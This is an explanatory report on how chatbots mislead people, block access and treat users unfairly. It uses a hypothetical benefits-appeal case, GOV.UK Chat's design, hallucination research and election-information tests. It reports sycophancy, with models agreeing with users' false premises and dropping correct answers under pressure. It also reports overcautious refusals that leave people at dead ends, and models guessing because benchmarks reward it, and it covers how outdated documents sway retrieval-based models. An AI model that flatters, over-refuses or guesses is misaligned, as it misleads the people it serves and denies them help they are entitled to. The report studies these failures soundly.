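# How chatbots mislead people, block access to services and discriminate

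## What the three harms are and how a chatbot is put into service

A chatbot is a program that answers people in natural language. Older chatbots follow a prewritten script. Most newer ones run on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. Banks, airlines, shops and government departments use chatbots to answer questions that the public used to take to a web page or a member of staff. The British government built one, GOV.UK Chat, into its official app in May 2026, when the app had 563,000 registered users (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026). Nearly 70% of people who tried a 2023 prototype found it useful (Government Digital Service, *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026).

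Chatbots can also do harm in three main ways. A chatbot misleads someone when it gives a false, outdated or seriously incomplete answer and the person takes it as fact. It blocks access when it keeps a person from information or a service they need, either by declining to answer or by leaving no way to reach a human. It treats people unfairly when some get worse answers or decisions because of who they are or how they write, or when its output helps an unfair practice continue.

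None of these harms requires bad intent. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) uses "disinformation" for falsehoods created to mislead and "misinformation" for other falsehoods. A swindler who has a language model write fake letters from a benefits office is committing fraud, while the office's own chatbot is spreading misinformation if it answers an honest question with a wrong date. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) likewise distinguishes malicious use from accidents, which happen when a system's designers make a mistake in specifying what it should do.

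Motives can be hard to determine. The US government launched a chatbot on its America.gov site on 29 September 2026, and at first its answers contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Soon afterwards it stopped answering some political questions, though it continued to debunk other claims of his. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) mentions speculation that the administration had interfered, but the cause remains unclear. The person asking loses the same information whether an official ordered the chatbot not to answer or an over-cautious filter blocked the response. It therefore makes sense to classify the harm by what happened to the person and to examine motive separately.

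### One question, three bad conversations

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the harms. A woman's disability benefit stops, and the decision letter is dated 3 March. The office allows 30 days for an appeal, so her deadline is 2 April. She asks the chatbot on the office's website how long she has to appeal.

In the wrong-date version, the chatbot replies at once, in clear and friendly sentences, that she has 60 days to appeal, which was the rule until last year. She calculates that the deadline is 2 May, spends the first weeks of April collecting letters from her doctor, and posts the appeal on 20 April, eighteen days late.

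In the dead-end version, the chatbot replies that it cannot discuss appeals and links to the office's home page, where the same chatbot appears again. She rephrases the question and gets the same reply. The site has no button for reaching staff, and the recorded message on the phone line directs callers to the website. Nothing she has read is false, but she still does not know the date.

In the version where she gets a poorer answer, she writes in her second language, in a hurry, without punctuation and with "appeal" misspelled. The chatbot replies that appeals have a time limit and that she should check her letter. A neighbour with an identical letter asks the same thing in tidy standard English and gets the deadline, a link to the form, and a note that the office can accept a late appeal for good reason. Everything in both replies is true, and the unfairness is visible only when someone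 compares them, so an inspector who read the office's conversations one at a time would probably miss it.

Researchers at MIT's Center for Constructive Communication found that chatbots, including OpenAI's now rather old GPT-4, may give poorer answers to the users who could benefit most from them (Cohn, *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users*).

### From training to reply

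Two organisations share responsibility for what she reads. The developer is the company that trains the language model. The deployer is the company or public body that provides the chatbot to users, in this case the benefits office. Sometimes one company is both, as OpenAI is when somebody uses ChatGPT directly. More often the two are separate, as with GOV.UK Chat. Anthropic trains the Claude models behind it, and the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, uses them without further training. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published *GOV.UK Chat*, a technical record of the pilot version, in October 2025. It is a fair guide to how the invented office might have built its own chatbot.

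The developer carries out **pretraining**, and the office has no say in it. The developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model until it is good at predicting the next word. The model learns a great deal this way, but it doesn't gain a reliable way to tell true sentences from likely ones. Weidinger and colleagues give a toy example in which a model that has seen "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may assign a fair probability to "Leila owns a cat", which nobody wrote. A web-sized collection will contain old appeal rules, other countries' appeal rules, and forum posts that get the rules wrong. It will also contain a lot of standard English and much less of some other ways of writing, which matters to the woman in the poorer-answer version.

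**Training on human feedback** comes next, and the developer controls this too. People rate the model's answers, and their ratings train a second program, the reward model, to score answers automatically. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. Kenton and colleagues explain that this method is attractive because people can judge many things they could not demonstrate themselves. They also warn of a danger long recognised in badly run organisations, that of rewarding one thing while hoping for another. For example, a rater who has never heard of this benefits office can tell whether a reply sounds helpful but cannot easily check the office's deadline.

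Developers write down the behaviour that this training should produce, but the trained model does not fully match it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons. Training lags behind changes in the rules, sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, and cannot cover every situation that arises in real use. A model can also give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to wrong ones elsewhere.

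The deployer takes over with the **system prompt**, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user typically never sees. The office might instruct the chatbot to be polite, to stick to benefits, and not to discuss individual appeals. A lawyer may have added that last instruction to stop the chatbot from predicting who would win, but it is enough to produce the dead-end version.

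The developer still sets the outer limits. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the business that builds on the model, then the user's. (OpenAI calls this deployer the "developer", and Anthropic calls it the "operator".) OpenAI gives deployers "broad latitude", arguing that a business that restricts its users too tightly will lose out in an open market. That may well hold for shops, but a benefits office has no competitors, so a claimant who finds its chatbot useless cannot take her claim elsewhere.

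OpenAI also makes promises to the users of its own products, such as easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information and openness about the rules behind the answers. It encourages deployers to do the same but does not require it, and notes that people can always use OpenAI's own products instead. That is a reasonable fallback for a general question, but it helps less with a matter that only the office can settle.

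Before GOV.UK Chat looks anything up, it **sorts the question**. Simple pattern-matching rejects any message that appears to contain a phone number, email address or card number, and the user gets a notice saying so. The language model then assigns the message to a type, such as a greeting, a request for advice, or a question that published guidance can answer. GDS defined the types, but Anthropic's model chooses among them, so control is shared at this point. "Should I appeal, and by when?" is both a request for advice and a factual question, and a system that classifies it as advice may never answer the part about the deadline.

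The deployer handles **retrieval**, the step that looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The Government Digital Service (GDS) starts with more than 700,000 pages, filters out those that are likely to contain personal data or are otherwise unsuitable, and keeps about 100,000. Software splits these into about 700,000 passages and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then does the same with the question and selects the passages whose numbers are closest. GDS re-ranks the results to favour current and relevant documents. An office that skips the re-ranking could easily retrieve the outdated version of a page. Its old page about 60 days and its new page about 30 days answer the question in nearly the same words, and similarity in meaning doesn't show which rule is in force.

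The model then writes **the answer**, and control is again mixed. GDS instructs the model to rely only on the guidance it has received, and to give a partial answer where the guidance covers only part of the question. A language model then checks the draft for tone, quality and unwanted advice. The user sees the result with links to the source pages and a reminder to check them.

Even so, MITRE (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, warned that the outputs of such systems are hard for deployers to predict. It cited Air Canada, which had to refund a passenger in February 2024 after its chatbot gave the passenger wrong information.

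Some questions get no answer. In pilots, GOV.UK Chat answered 88% of the questions within its scope, according to Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*, so about one in eight went unanswered. The first pilot alone drew 23,838 questions from 10,136 people, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) by the Government Digital Service (GDS). GDS considers a partial answer, or none, better than a misleading one.

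Anthropic's guidance for its models, *Claude's Constitution*, has a different emphasis. Askell and Carlsmith write there that unhelpfulness is never "trivially" safe, and that a model should be open about declining to help. The two positions are still close, because declining does little damage when the person has another way to get help and knows it, but a lot when the chatbot was the only way.

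The last step, **escalation**, means handing the conversation to a person who can resolve it. It determines whether a user the chatbot has failed has somewhere else to go. The deployer alone decides whether to offer it, and has to pay the staff. DSIT describes no such handover in its record of the GOV.UK Chat pilot. Under human review, DSIT says that users can see which pages informed the answer and should check them. Under appeals, it says that the tool makes no decisions. That is true, but it would not help the woman who posted her form on 20 April. Trendall reports that the government also hopes the chatbot will take pressure off its existing service channels, which a stranded user would try next.

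### Where the categories come from

Researchers anticipated much of this when most customer-service chatbots did not yet run on language models. In work done between autumn 2020 and summer 2021, Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, listed 21 risks in six areas: discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; leaks of private or sensitive information; misinformation; malicious use; harms from human-computer interaction; and broader effects on jobs, access and the environment.

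The areas have different causes. Discrimination arises because a model reproduces the patterns of its training text, including its injustices. Misinformation arises because a model can give high probability to false statements. The interaction harms arise because users may trust a fluent, human-sounding system more than they should. Distinguishing the areas is useful because they need different remedies. A better document index might correct the wrong date without helping the claimant who got a less detailed reply because of her spelling.

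Risks in one area also add to risks in another. Weidinger and colleagues argue that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people rely on it heavily and its rare mistakes then do more damage. They classed misinformation and discrimination as risks already observed, and over-reliance on human-like systems as one they anticipated.

The list has no separate area for blocked access. The discussion of access covers hardware, internet connections and skills, but two of the paper's examples come close to blocked access. A model gives a full answer to a question about dolphins in English but replies that it does not know when asked the same question in Czech. Another system, which avoids topics associated with hate speech, fails to give information about the Holocaust. The gap is understandable in a study of models, because a model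 can only block a claimant from reaching a benefits office if a deployer puts it there and removes the other ways to reach the office.

Weidinger and colleagues separate two kinds of unfair treatment. Allocative harm is the unfair distribution of goods or opportunities, such as jobs, loans or benefits. Representational harm is the stereotyped or demeaning portrayal of a group. A model that screens CVs and passes over good applicants from one group causes allocative harm. In one test, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of cases. This is representational harm even if nobody lost a job because of it.

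Talat and Blodgett (2025), in *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing*, add two more kinds of harm. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a technology works better for some groups than for others. Experiential harm is the effect on how people think and feel. As an example of experiential harm, they cite an experiment with voice assistants that misheard Black users more often than white users. The Black participants came away more self-conscious and with lower self-esteem.

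A single reply can cause several of these harms. The vague answer about "a time limit" is a quality-of-service harm as soon as the claimant receives it. If it causes her to miss the 2 April deadline while her neighbour meets it, she loses a chance at the money that her neighbour keeps, and the harm is also allocative. If the chatbot had replied in baby talk because of her spelling, the harm would have been representational as well. If she closes the window thinking that she is too stupid to deal with the office, the harm is also experiential. She may have little recourse, since anti-discrimination law, as Weidinger and colleagues point out, does not typically cover social class or education, and a person's writing reveals both. A chatbot can also mislead people, block their access and treat them unfairly at the same time. For example, it could give the outdated 60-day limit mainly to people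 who write as she does, and then offer them nobody to ask.

The overlap makes the harms harder to fix. Weidinger and colleagues warn that reducing one risk can worsen another. Their example is filters against toxic language, which wrongly flag African American English more often than other writing. The benefits office faces a similar trade-off. If it responds to the wrong date by forbidding the chatbot to mention deadlines, the chatbot will stop giving claimants wrong dates, but it will also be unable to help anyone who asks about a deadline.

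## Why chatbots give false, outdated or incomplete answers

The 60-day answer that led the claimant to miss her deadline could have had several causes. The model may have made the number up because nothing in its training text settled the matter. The office's search may have retrieved an old page. Or the claimant may have typed "I've got 60 days, haven't I?" and the model agreed. To prevent a repeat, the office has to know which cause was responsible, because a fix for one can make another worse.

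### Made-up answers

Much of the recent work on made-up answers builds on *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

Their explanation starts with sorting, which is an easier job than writing. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half plausible but false, and a program that has to tell which is which. A language model can serve as that program. It assigns a probability to every statement, so one can set a cut-off and count everything above it as true. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which sorts badly in this way must also produce errors when it writes:

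writing errors ≥ 2 × sorting errors − (valid answers ÷ plausible wrong answers) − δ

"Writing errors" is the share of the model's output that is false, and "sorting errors" is the share of the pile that is sorted wrongly. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the text it learned from, just as a weather forecaster's probabilities are out of line if it rains more often than they imply. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small. If the model's probabilities for likely statements were all slightly too high, scaling them down would improve its predictions, and training would make that adjustment.

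If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The cut-off in the proof is one divided by the number of plausible wrong answers, here 1/364. Each date's probability is just below the cut-off, so the sorter rejects them all, including the right one. The right date makes up half the pile, so the sorter is wrong half the time. The formula then gives 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. This is consistent with guessing at random, which gives a wrong date 364 times in 365.

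A model could avoid the bound by answering "I don't know" to every question. But pretraining trains it to imitate text, and biographies and obituaries state the date, so it learns to give a date too.

Models rarely misspell words or get Einstein's birthday wrong, because spelling follows patterns and Einstein's birthday appears often in the training text. They make more mistakes with arbitrary facts that appear rarely. Kalai and colleagues calculate a minimum error rate for such facts with a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which uses the share of observations that have occurred exactly once to estimate how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text occur only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Similarly, a chatbot answering questions about benefits should be more likely to get a local tribunal's opening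 hours wrong than the national appeal deadline, which appears more often in the training text.

Rarity does not explain every error. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the successor paper published in *Nature* in 2026, points out that models have often invented references to books and articles, even though these are mentioned in many places. The likely reason is that a neural network is a poor substitute for a catalogue. Models can also miscount letters because they process text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while a related model correctly counted one after spelling the word out.

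The theory also explains little about outdated facts. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text is free of errors, and argue that real text can only make things worse. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in the 2024 theory from which their work grew, a "fact" is any statement that the source documents could contain. By that definition, the 60-day rule is still a fact if enough old pages repeat it.

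### Why models keep guessing

Kalai and colleagues do not think hallucination is inevitable. A program that used a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Training after pretraining could make a language model say "I don't know" more often instead of guessing. They argue that this training has not done so enough because developers compare models on tests that reward guessing.

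"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave a little, though possibly less than for a fair answer with a factual error in it. When "I don't know" earns nothing, guessing raises a model's expected score however unsure it is, just as a student does better to guess on such an exam than to leave a blank. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a one-in-365 chance of earning a point.

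Their remedy is to state the price of a mistake in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. A model that is right with probability p can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

if it answers, and this is above zero only when p is greater than t.

Suppose the model is 60% confident and t is 0.75. The penalty for a wrong answer is then 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) The expected score for answering is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain and score zero. Under ordinary right-or-wrong grading, the same guess has an expected score of 0.6, so the model should answer, even though it knows no more than before.

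The right threshold depends on what the answer is for. The *Nature* paper contrasts a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up load limit for a lift. A made-up appeal deadline is closer to the load limit in the harm it could do. If a wrong date does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, t should be 0.9, so a chatbot that is 85% sure should send the claimant to a human or to her letter instead of giving a date.

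### What abstention costs

A model abstains when it declines to answer because it is unsure. Declining because a rule forbids the answer is a refusal. The effect of abstention is easiest to see on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the original paper, compares two of the company's small models on this test. The *Nature* paper reports a run of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the same test, with and without a simple check. For the check, the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that its answers disagreed.

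| Model on SimpleQA | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with the check | 61% | 9% | 30% |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini above its successor, GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini was wrong nearly three times as often. The two models seem to contain about the same amount of knowledge. In the *Nature* paper's own tests, GPT-5-mini got 22% right and 77% wrong when instructed not to abstain, almost the same as o4-mini's results. GPT-5-mini's lower error rate therefore came mostly from leaving more questions unanswered.

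For Gemini 3 Pro, the check removed 19 wrong answers per hundred questions but also lost 10 right ones. That is worse on accuracy alone, but with a penalty of 3 points per mistake, the score rises from −0.13 to +0.34 per question. The check is worthwhile whenever a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good, and wrong answers about benefits, tax or medicine easily do that much harm. The check also costs more to run, because the model has to do three pieces of work instead of one. And 30 people in every hundred now leave without an answer, which is acceptable only if a member of staff can help them.

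Telling a model the threshold works only partly. In the same *Nature* study, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores, which were worse than if they had not answered any questions.

Small models may not respond usefully to the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models. With the threshold at 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding one line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised that to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Even when the prompt stated the probability that an answer was correct, the threshold had little effect on the models' responses.

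An office that adds "say so if you are not sure" to its system prompt could therefore see many more abstentions and wrongly conclude that the chatbot now abstains on the questions it would otherwise get wrong. The office would need to check which questions go unanswered. Larger models can also misjudge when to abstain. Moon cites earlier work in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions although its instructions set the threshold at only 10%.

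Models appear to have some internal signal of confidence that affects whether they answer, as *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues, but it is hard to make that signal accurate and responsive to the stakes. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses a version of the same scoring rule, notes that the rule supplies an incentive but cannot guarantee that the model can accurately estimate its own chance of success. Moon also tried having a separate program, instead of the model, decide whether to answer by applying the threshold to a corrected confidence score. This beat the one-line instruction at a threshold of 0.5 when Moon tuned the correction on the test questions themselves. When Moon tuned it on one set of questions and applied it to another, it did worse than the instruction at 0.75. A deployer would have to tune such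 a filter on its own users' questions, which means paying experts to mark many answers.

### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

Letting a model look things up can reduce made-up answers caused by gaps in its training text. On FActScore, a test that checks long answers claim by claim, OpenAI measured a hallucination rate of 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking without web browsing and 1.0% with it. GOV.UK Chat, which draws only on published guidance, improved from 76% accuracy at its earliest benchmark to 90%, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*. GDS attributes the improvement to its data scientists and better underlying models.

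The remaining errors have different causes from the invented birthday. The search can return an old page or a page for the wrong place, and the model can misread the right page or leave an exception out of its answer.

**Old pages** are a serious problem because models tend to rely on what a search returns. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the official answer had been reversed, then gave models the outdated document. This changed 30% of one Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's from right to wrong, although the prompt did not ask the models to trust the document. When the prompt told them to follow it, the figures rose to 66% and 75%.

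The instruction to "rely only on the guidance provided" roughly doubled the damage from an outdated page, but it is also the standard protection against made-up answers. GDS gives its model an instruction of this kind. The office cannot drop retrieval either, because the models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials.

One remedy is to filter or re-rank the search results before they reach the model. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tested this on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The model answered 70.8% of questions correctly when it received only good documents. Adding outdated ones lowered that to 64.6%, and adding a natural mixture of unhelpful documents lowered it to 55.6%. Filtering lowered the scores in those two settings slightly further, to 62.5% and 52.8%. It did help against one kind of document written to mislead,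 raising accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6%. An old government page doesn't look suspicious, so a filter may well have little basis for removing it.

Telling the model when a rule applies looks more promising. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 of their reversals, kept the old document the same and changed only the date for which the model had to answer. They found that information about when a rule is valid directly affects the model's decision. An office could therefore label each passage with the dates between which it applies, but someone would have to keep those dates correct on every page.

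Chatbots can give answers that are correct for **the wrong jurisdiction**. *Right Number, Wrong State?* (2026) studies models that give one US state's policy figures to people asking about another. Its data include income limits for public health insurance. Such an error is hard to spot because the number is real, and a quick web search may seem to confirm it. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) finds that the language of a question also affects which country's institutions a chatbot assumes the user means. Someone in Texas who asks in Spanish how to file a complaint could be given the procedure for Spain.

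The chatbot can ask where the person lives, or say that the answer depends on it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating. A bad answer states one deadline as if it applied everywhere. The paper also marks down a flat refusal to discuss housing law, which is safe but useless. A good answer explains that the deadline depends on the jurisdiction, the lease, the date of notice and the forum. The tenant then has to answer an extra question, or read a longer answer and apply it to her own case. There is little evidence on how many errors this approach prevents.

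A chatbot can **misread** a page even when it has found the right one. GPT-5.4-mini scored 70.8% when given only good documents, so it still got about three in ten questions wrong. The test covered fast-changing facts and included some hard questions, and a question about a benefits deadline should be easier. Still, the score shows that perfect search would not prevent every mistake. Automatically checking each draft answer, as GOV.UK Chat does, makes every answer slower and more expensive, and the checking model can misread too.

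**Missing exceptions** are the hardest of these faults to see, because every sentence in the answer may be true. GDS counts an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content, and says that "inaccurate" answers often answer some parts of a question and miss others. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), legal experts who reviewed chatbot advice said it gave people an incomplete picture of their options and the risks. A personal injury expert noted that chatbots, including Claude Haiku 4.5, did not ask people who had been in a car accident about neurological injuries.

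A chatbot would catch more exceptions if it asked more questions, as lawyers do, but lawyers owe their clients confidentiality. In the same audit, an immigration expert objected that a chatbot had put the user at risk by asking for sensitive information without that protection. A chatbot can avoid this risk by listing every exception instead, but its answer would then be as long as the official page the person wanted to avoid reading.

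These failures compound. As an invented example, suppose the search finds the current page for the right place 90% of the time, the model then reads it correctly 95% of the time, and the answer includes the exception that matters 90% of the time. The chance of a fully correct answer is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.77, so nearly one person in four gets a wrong or incomplete answer even though no step fails more than one time in ten. Perfecting the search would raise the total only to about 0.86. To reach 95% overall, each of the three steps would have to succeed more than 98% of the time. This is why a team can improve one component a great deal and users hardly notice.

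### When the mistake is in the question

People often ask questions that contain a mistake, and a model can give a false answer by treating the mistake as true. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* uses the question of why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the US Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage. She in fact joined the majority. The paper's example of a bad answer is that she dissented because she wanted to leave marriage policy to the states.

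Pretraining probably contributes to this, because in ordinary text a question that begins "Why did" is usually followed by a reason and only occasionally by a correction. Declining to answer does not solve the problem either. In the paper's example, the over-cautious reply is that the model cannot discuss the case without a citation, which leaves the user with the same false belief about who dissented. The user needs to be told that the premise is wrong and who did dissent.

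Some false premises are less obvious because they lie in what the user wants. The legal experts in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* criticised chatbots for answering the question as asked without finding out about the person's situation. For example, a homeowner facing foreclosure may ask how to delay the sale. One expert argued that understanding the homeowner's finances first is most important, because there may be an alternative to foreclosure, or a delay may be worthwhile only if it leaves time to sell the house for more. A chatbot that correctly explains how to delay the sale can still leave the homeowner worse off.

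*A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, describes how training on human feedback makes models helpful but also induces "sycophancy", a systematic tendency to agree with users and avoid contradicting them. For example, a rater who believes that a deadline is 60 days may well prefer a reply that confirms this to one that disputes it. Many such ratings would train the model to agree with users.

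Pressure on a chatbot to agree with the user can build over a conversation. University of Arizona News reports that research at the university assessed seven models and found that misinformed pressure and argument swayed them. This weakness might not show up in a single exchange. For example, a chatbot might give a claimant the right date, then apologise and give the wrong one when the claimant replies, "no, my friend had 60 days".

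Fewer remedies have measured results for this problem than for made-up answers. Retrieval should help, because it gives the model a current page to check the user's belief against. Developers can also train models to keep their answers when users object, but such models may then reject correct objections. If the chatbot has retrieved the old page that says 60 days and the claimant objects that her letter says 30, she is right, and the chatbot should accept the correction. It should respond to her evidence, not her insistence, and a test that only counts how often a model changes its answer does not distinguish between the two.

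### How often current models get facts wrong

The latest public figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and business (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The net score runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise it, wrong answers lower it, and abstentions count as zero. This is the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues with t set to 0.5.

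Progress has been quick. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave about as many wrong answers as right ones. By spring 2026 the top score was 33. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then had the highest accuracy, with 57% of answers right, but its net score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was only 20, which implies that about 37% were wrong. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, it gave wrong answers more often than its rivals and declined to answer less often.

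Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 currently leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67. It got 79% of the questions right and about 12% wrong, and left about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. The improvement is probably larger than these numbers show, because the October 2026 revision dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on the new set.

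The same page reports a "hallucination rate" that is easy to misread. It is the share of the questions a model failed to get right that it answered wrongly, instead of abstaining or answering in part. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%, but this does not mean that 4% of their answers are false. Out of every 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.2 failed to get 21 right and answered about 12 of those wrongly, so its rate is somewhat over half. The tiny LFM3-1.7B is close behind the two Gemini models, at 8%. A model that knows very little can do well on this measure if it admits what it doesn't know. For the public, the share of all questions that get a wrong answer is a better guide, alongside the share that get no answer.

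Even that share does not show how often a chatbot would be wrong at a benefits office. The questions in AA-Omniscience are difficult and test recall, so a chatbot that looks up answers to everyday questions should be wrong less often. But a test made up of single questions with short factual answers cannot detect a missing exception, and it does not cover what happens when a user argues. The *Nature* paper notes that its own experiments also simplify by sorting every reply into right, wrong or abstained. A reply such as "I would guess 30 days, but check your letter" fits none of these categories well, though it may be the most useful thing a chatbot could say.

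Some newer tests use questions closer to those people ask. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 22,000 questions about British government services. The Open Data Institute, where several of these researchers work, points to high levels of inconsistency in current systems and wants chatbots to keep to authoritative sources and make uncertainty clear. Because results from one country may not hold in another, *CIVI* (2026) tests ten leading models with web search on government information from several countries and levels of government. It also records how often the pages they cite come from an official source.

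Among deployed systems, GOV.UK Chat's 90% success rate is a useful figure because GDS applies a strict standard and counts incomplete answers as failures. At that rate, about 10,000 of every 100,000 answers would fall short, some only trivially. GDS also says that the chatbot does better than widely used consumer assistants on government questions. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* reports on trials by LITRG, a British group that works on tax for people with low incomes. LITRG found the chatbot helpful for pointing people to the right pages, but thought its accuracy might still be limited and advised taxpayers to check its answers against their own circumstances.

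## How often chatbots mislead people about public matters

Most tests of chatbots on public information have been about elections. Voting rules vary by US state and change between elections, and a voter who follows a wrong answer may lose the chance to vote. Official websites publish the right answers. Since 2024, several groups have asked chatbots voters' questions and checked the replies. Their headline failure rates range from 0% to 90%. Chatbots improved over that time, but much of the spread comes from what each group asked and counted as a failure.

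### The 2024 test

*Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Proof News, 2024) reports an early test by the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study. In January 2024, more than 40 election officials and AI experts put 26 questions to five models and rated the 130 answers. A majority of raters judged 51% of the answers inaccurate, 38% incomplete and 40% harmful.

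All five models failed a question about wearing a "MAGA" hat, a sign of support for Donald Trump, to vote in Texas, which bans campaign clothing at polling places. Four of the five said that voter registration in Nevada would close weeks before the election, although the state has let people register on election day since 2019. Francisco Aguilar, Nevada's secretary of state and one of the testers, said that anyone who used the chatbot close to election day "would have never voted".

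The raters called an answer harmful if, for example, it might discourage people from voting or mislead them about the work of election officials. They judged only the text of the answers, which no voter had acted on. They also disagreed a good deal. If one rater's objection is enough to count an answer as inaccurate, the inaccurate share rises from 51% to 63%.

Meta, whose Llama 2 was among the weakest models tested, called the analysis "meaningless" because the testers had used a model meant for developers, not its public chatbot. Proof News replied that many apps run on such models, so voters may use them without knowing it. Both points are fair. The sample was also small, at 130 answers, and all five models are now obsolete.

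### Tests before the 2026 midterms

*AI and Elections* (2026), by the American pro-democracy group States United, covers ChatGPT and the summaries at the top of Google's search results, the two AI products that American voters are most likely to come across. In autumn 2025 the group's researchers collected 497 answers about how to register to vote and when elections were in six states. They marked an answer as failed if any claim they could check was wrong. ChatGPT failed 8.2% of the time and Google 6.9%. In January and February 2026 they collected another 402 answers and found no errors.

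That is real progress, but the zero applies to fewer answers than it seems to. The second round used a longer list of questions but covered only three states. Partway through it, Google stopped writing summaries for many election questions and returned only a list of links, which cannot contain a false date. All 79 answers from one of the study's three set-ups were such lists, so at least about a fifth of the sample had almost no chance of failing.

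Some answers without errors were still of little use. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, and it mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of all its answers. Complete candidate lists were hard to give because people in Arizona were still entering the race while the researchers were asking their questions. Leaving out the website is harder to excuse, because a link to it does not go out of date when the rules change.

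*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) looks more closely at what goes wrong. The three researchers wrote the September report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and false information. In June 2026 they tested six developers' default free models in ten states. For each state they wrote 15 ordinary questions, such as whether a person can vote by mail, and five hostile ones that contained a false or misleading claim. They asked each question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search switched on, and collected 2,400 answers.

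Before marking the chatbots' answers to the ordinary questions, the researchers compiled a full answer to each question from official sources, including the deadlines and exceptions a voter would need. A language model then flagged possible faults in the chatbots' answers, and seven analysts decided the marks. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% were correct on the main point but incomplete or unclear, and 12% were outdated or plainly inaccurate.

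Many of the errors came from models giving old rules, which fits the trouble models have with outdated documents. In Arizona, a voter whose signature does not match the one on file has a few days to fix the problem. Five of the six models said the limit was five business days after the election, but for 2026 it was five calendar days. The election was on Tuesday 3 November, so a voter who trusted the old rule could have turned up on 10 November, two days after the deadline.

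Other errors would have done most people little harm. All six models produced the false claim, in at least one language, that Pennsylvania could reject a postal ballot just because the date on its outer envelope was wrong or missing. A 2025 court ruling had ended that rule. The error would only make people who have yet to post a ballot more careful about the date, but someone who has already posted one without a date might wrongly think their vote will not count.

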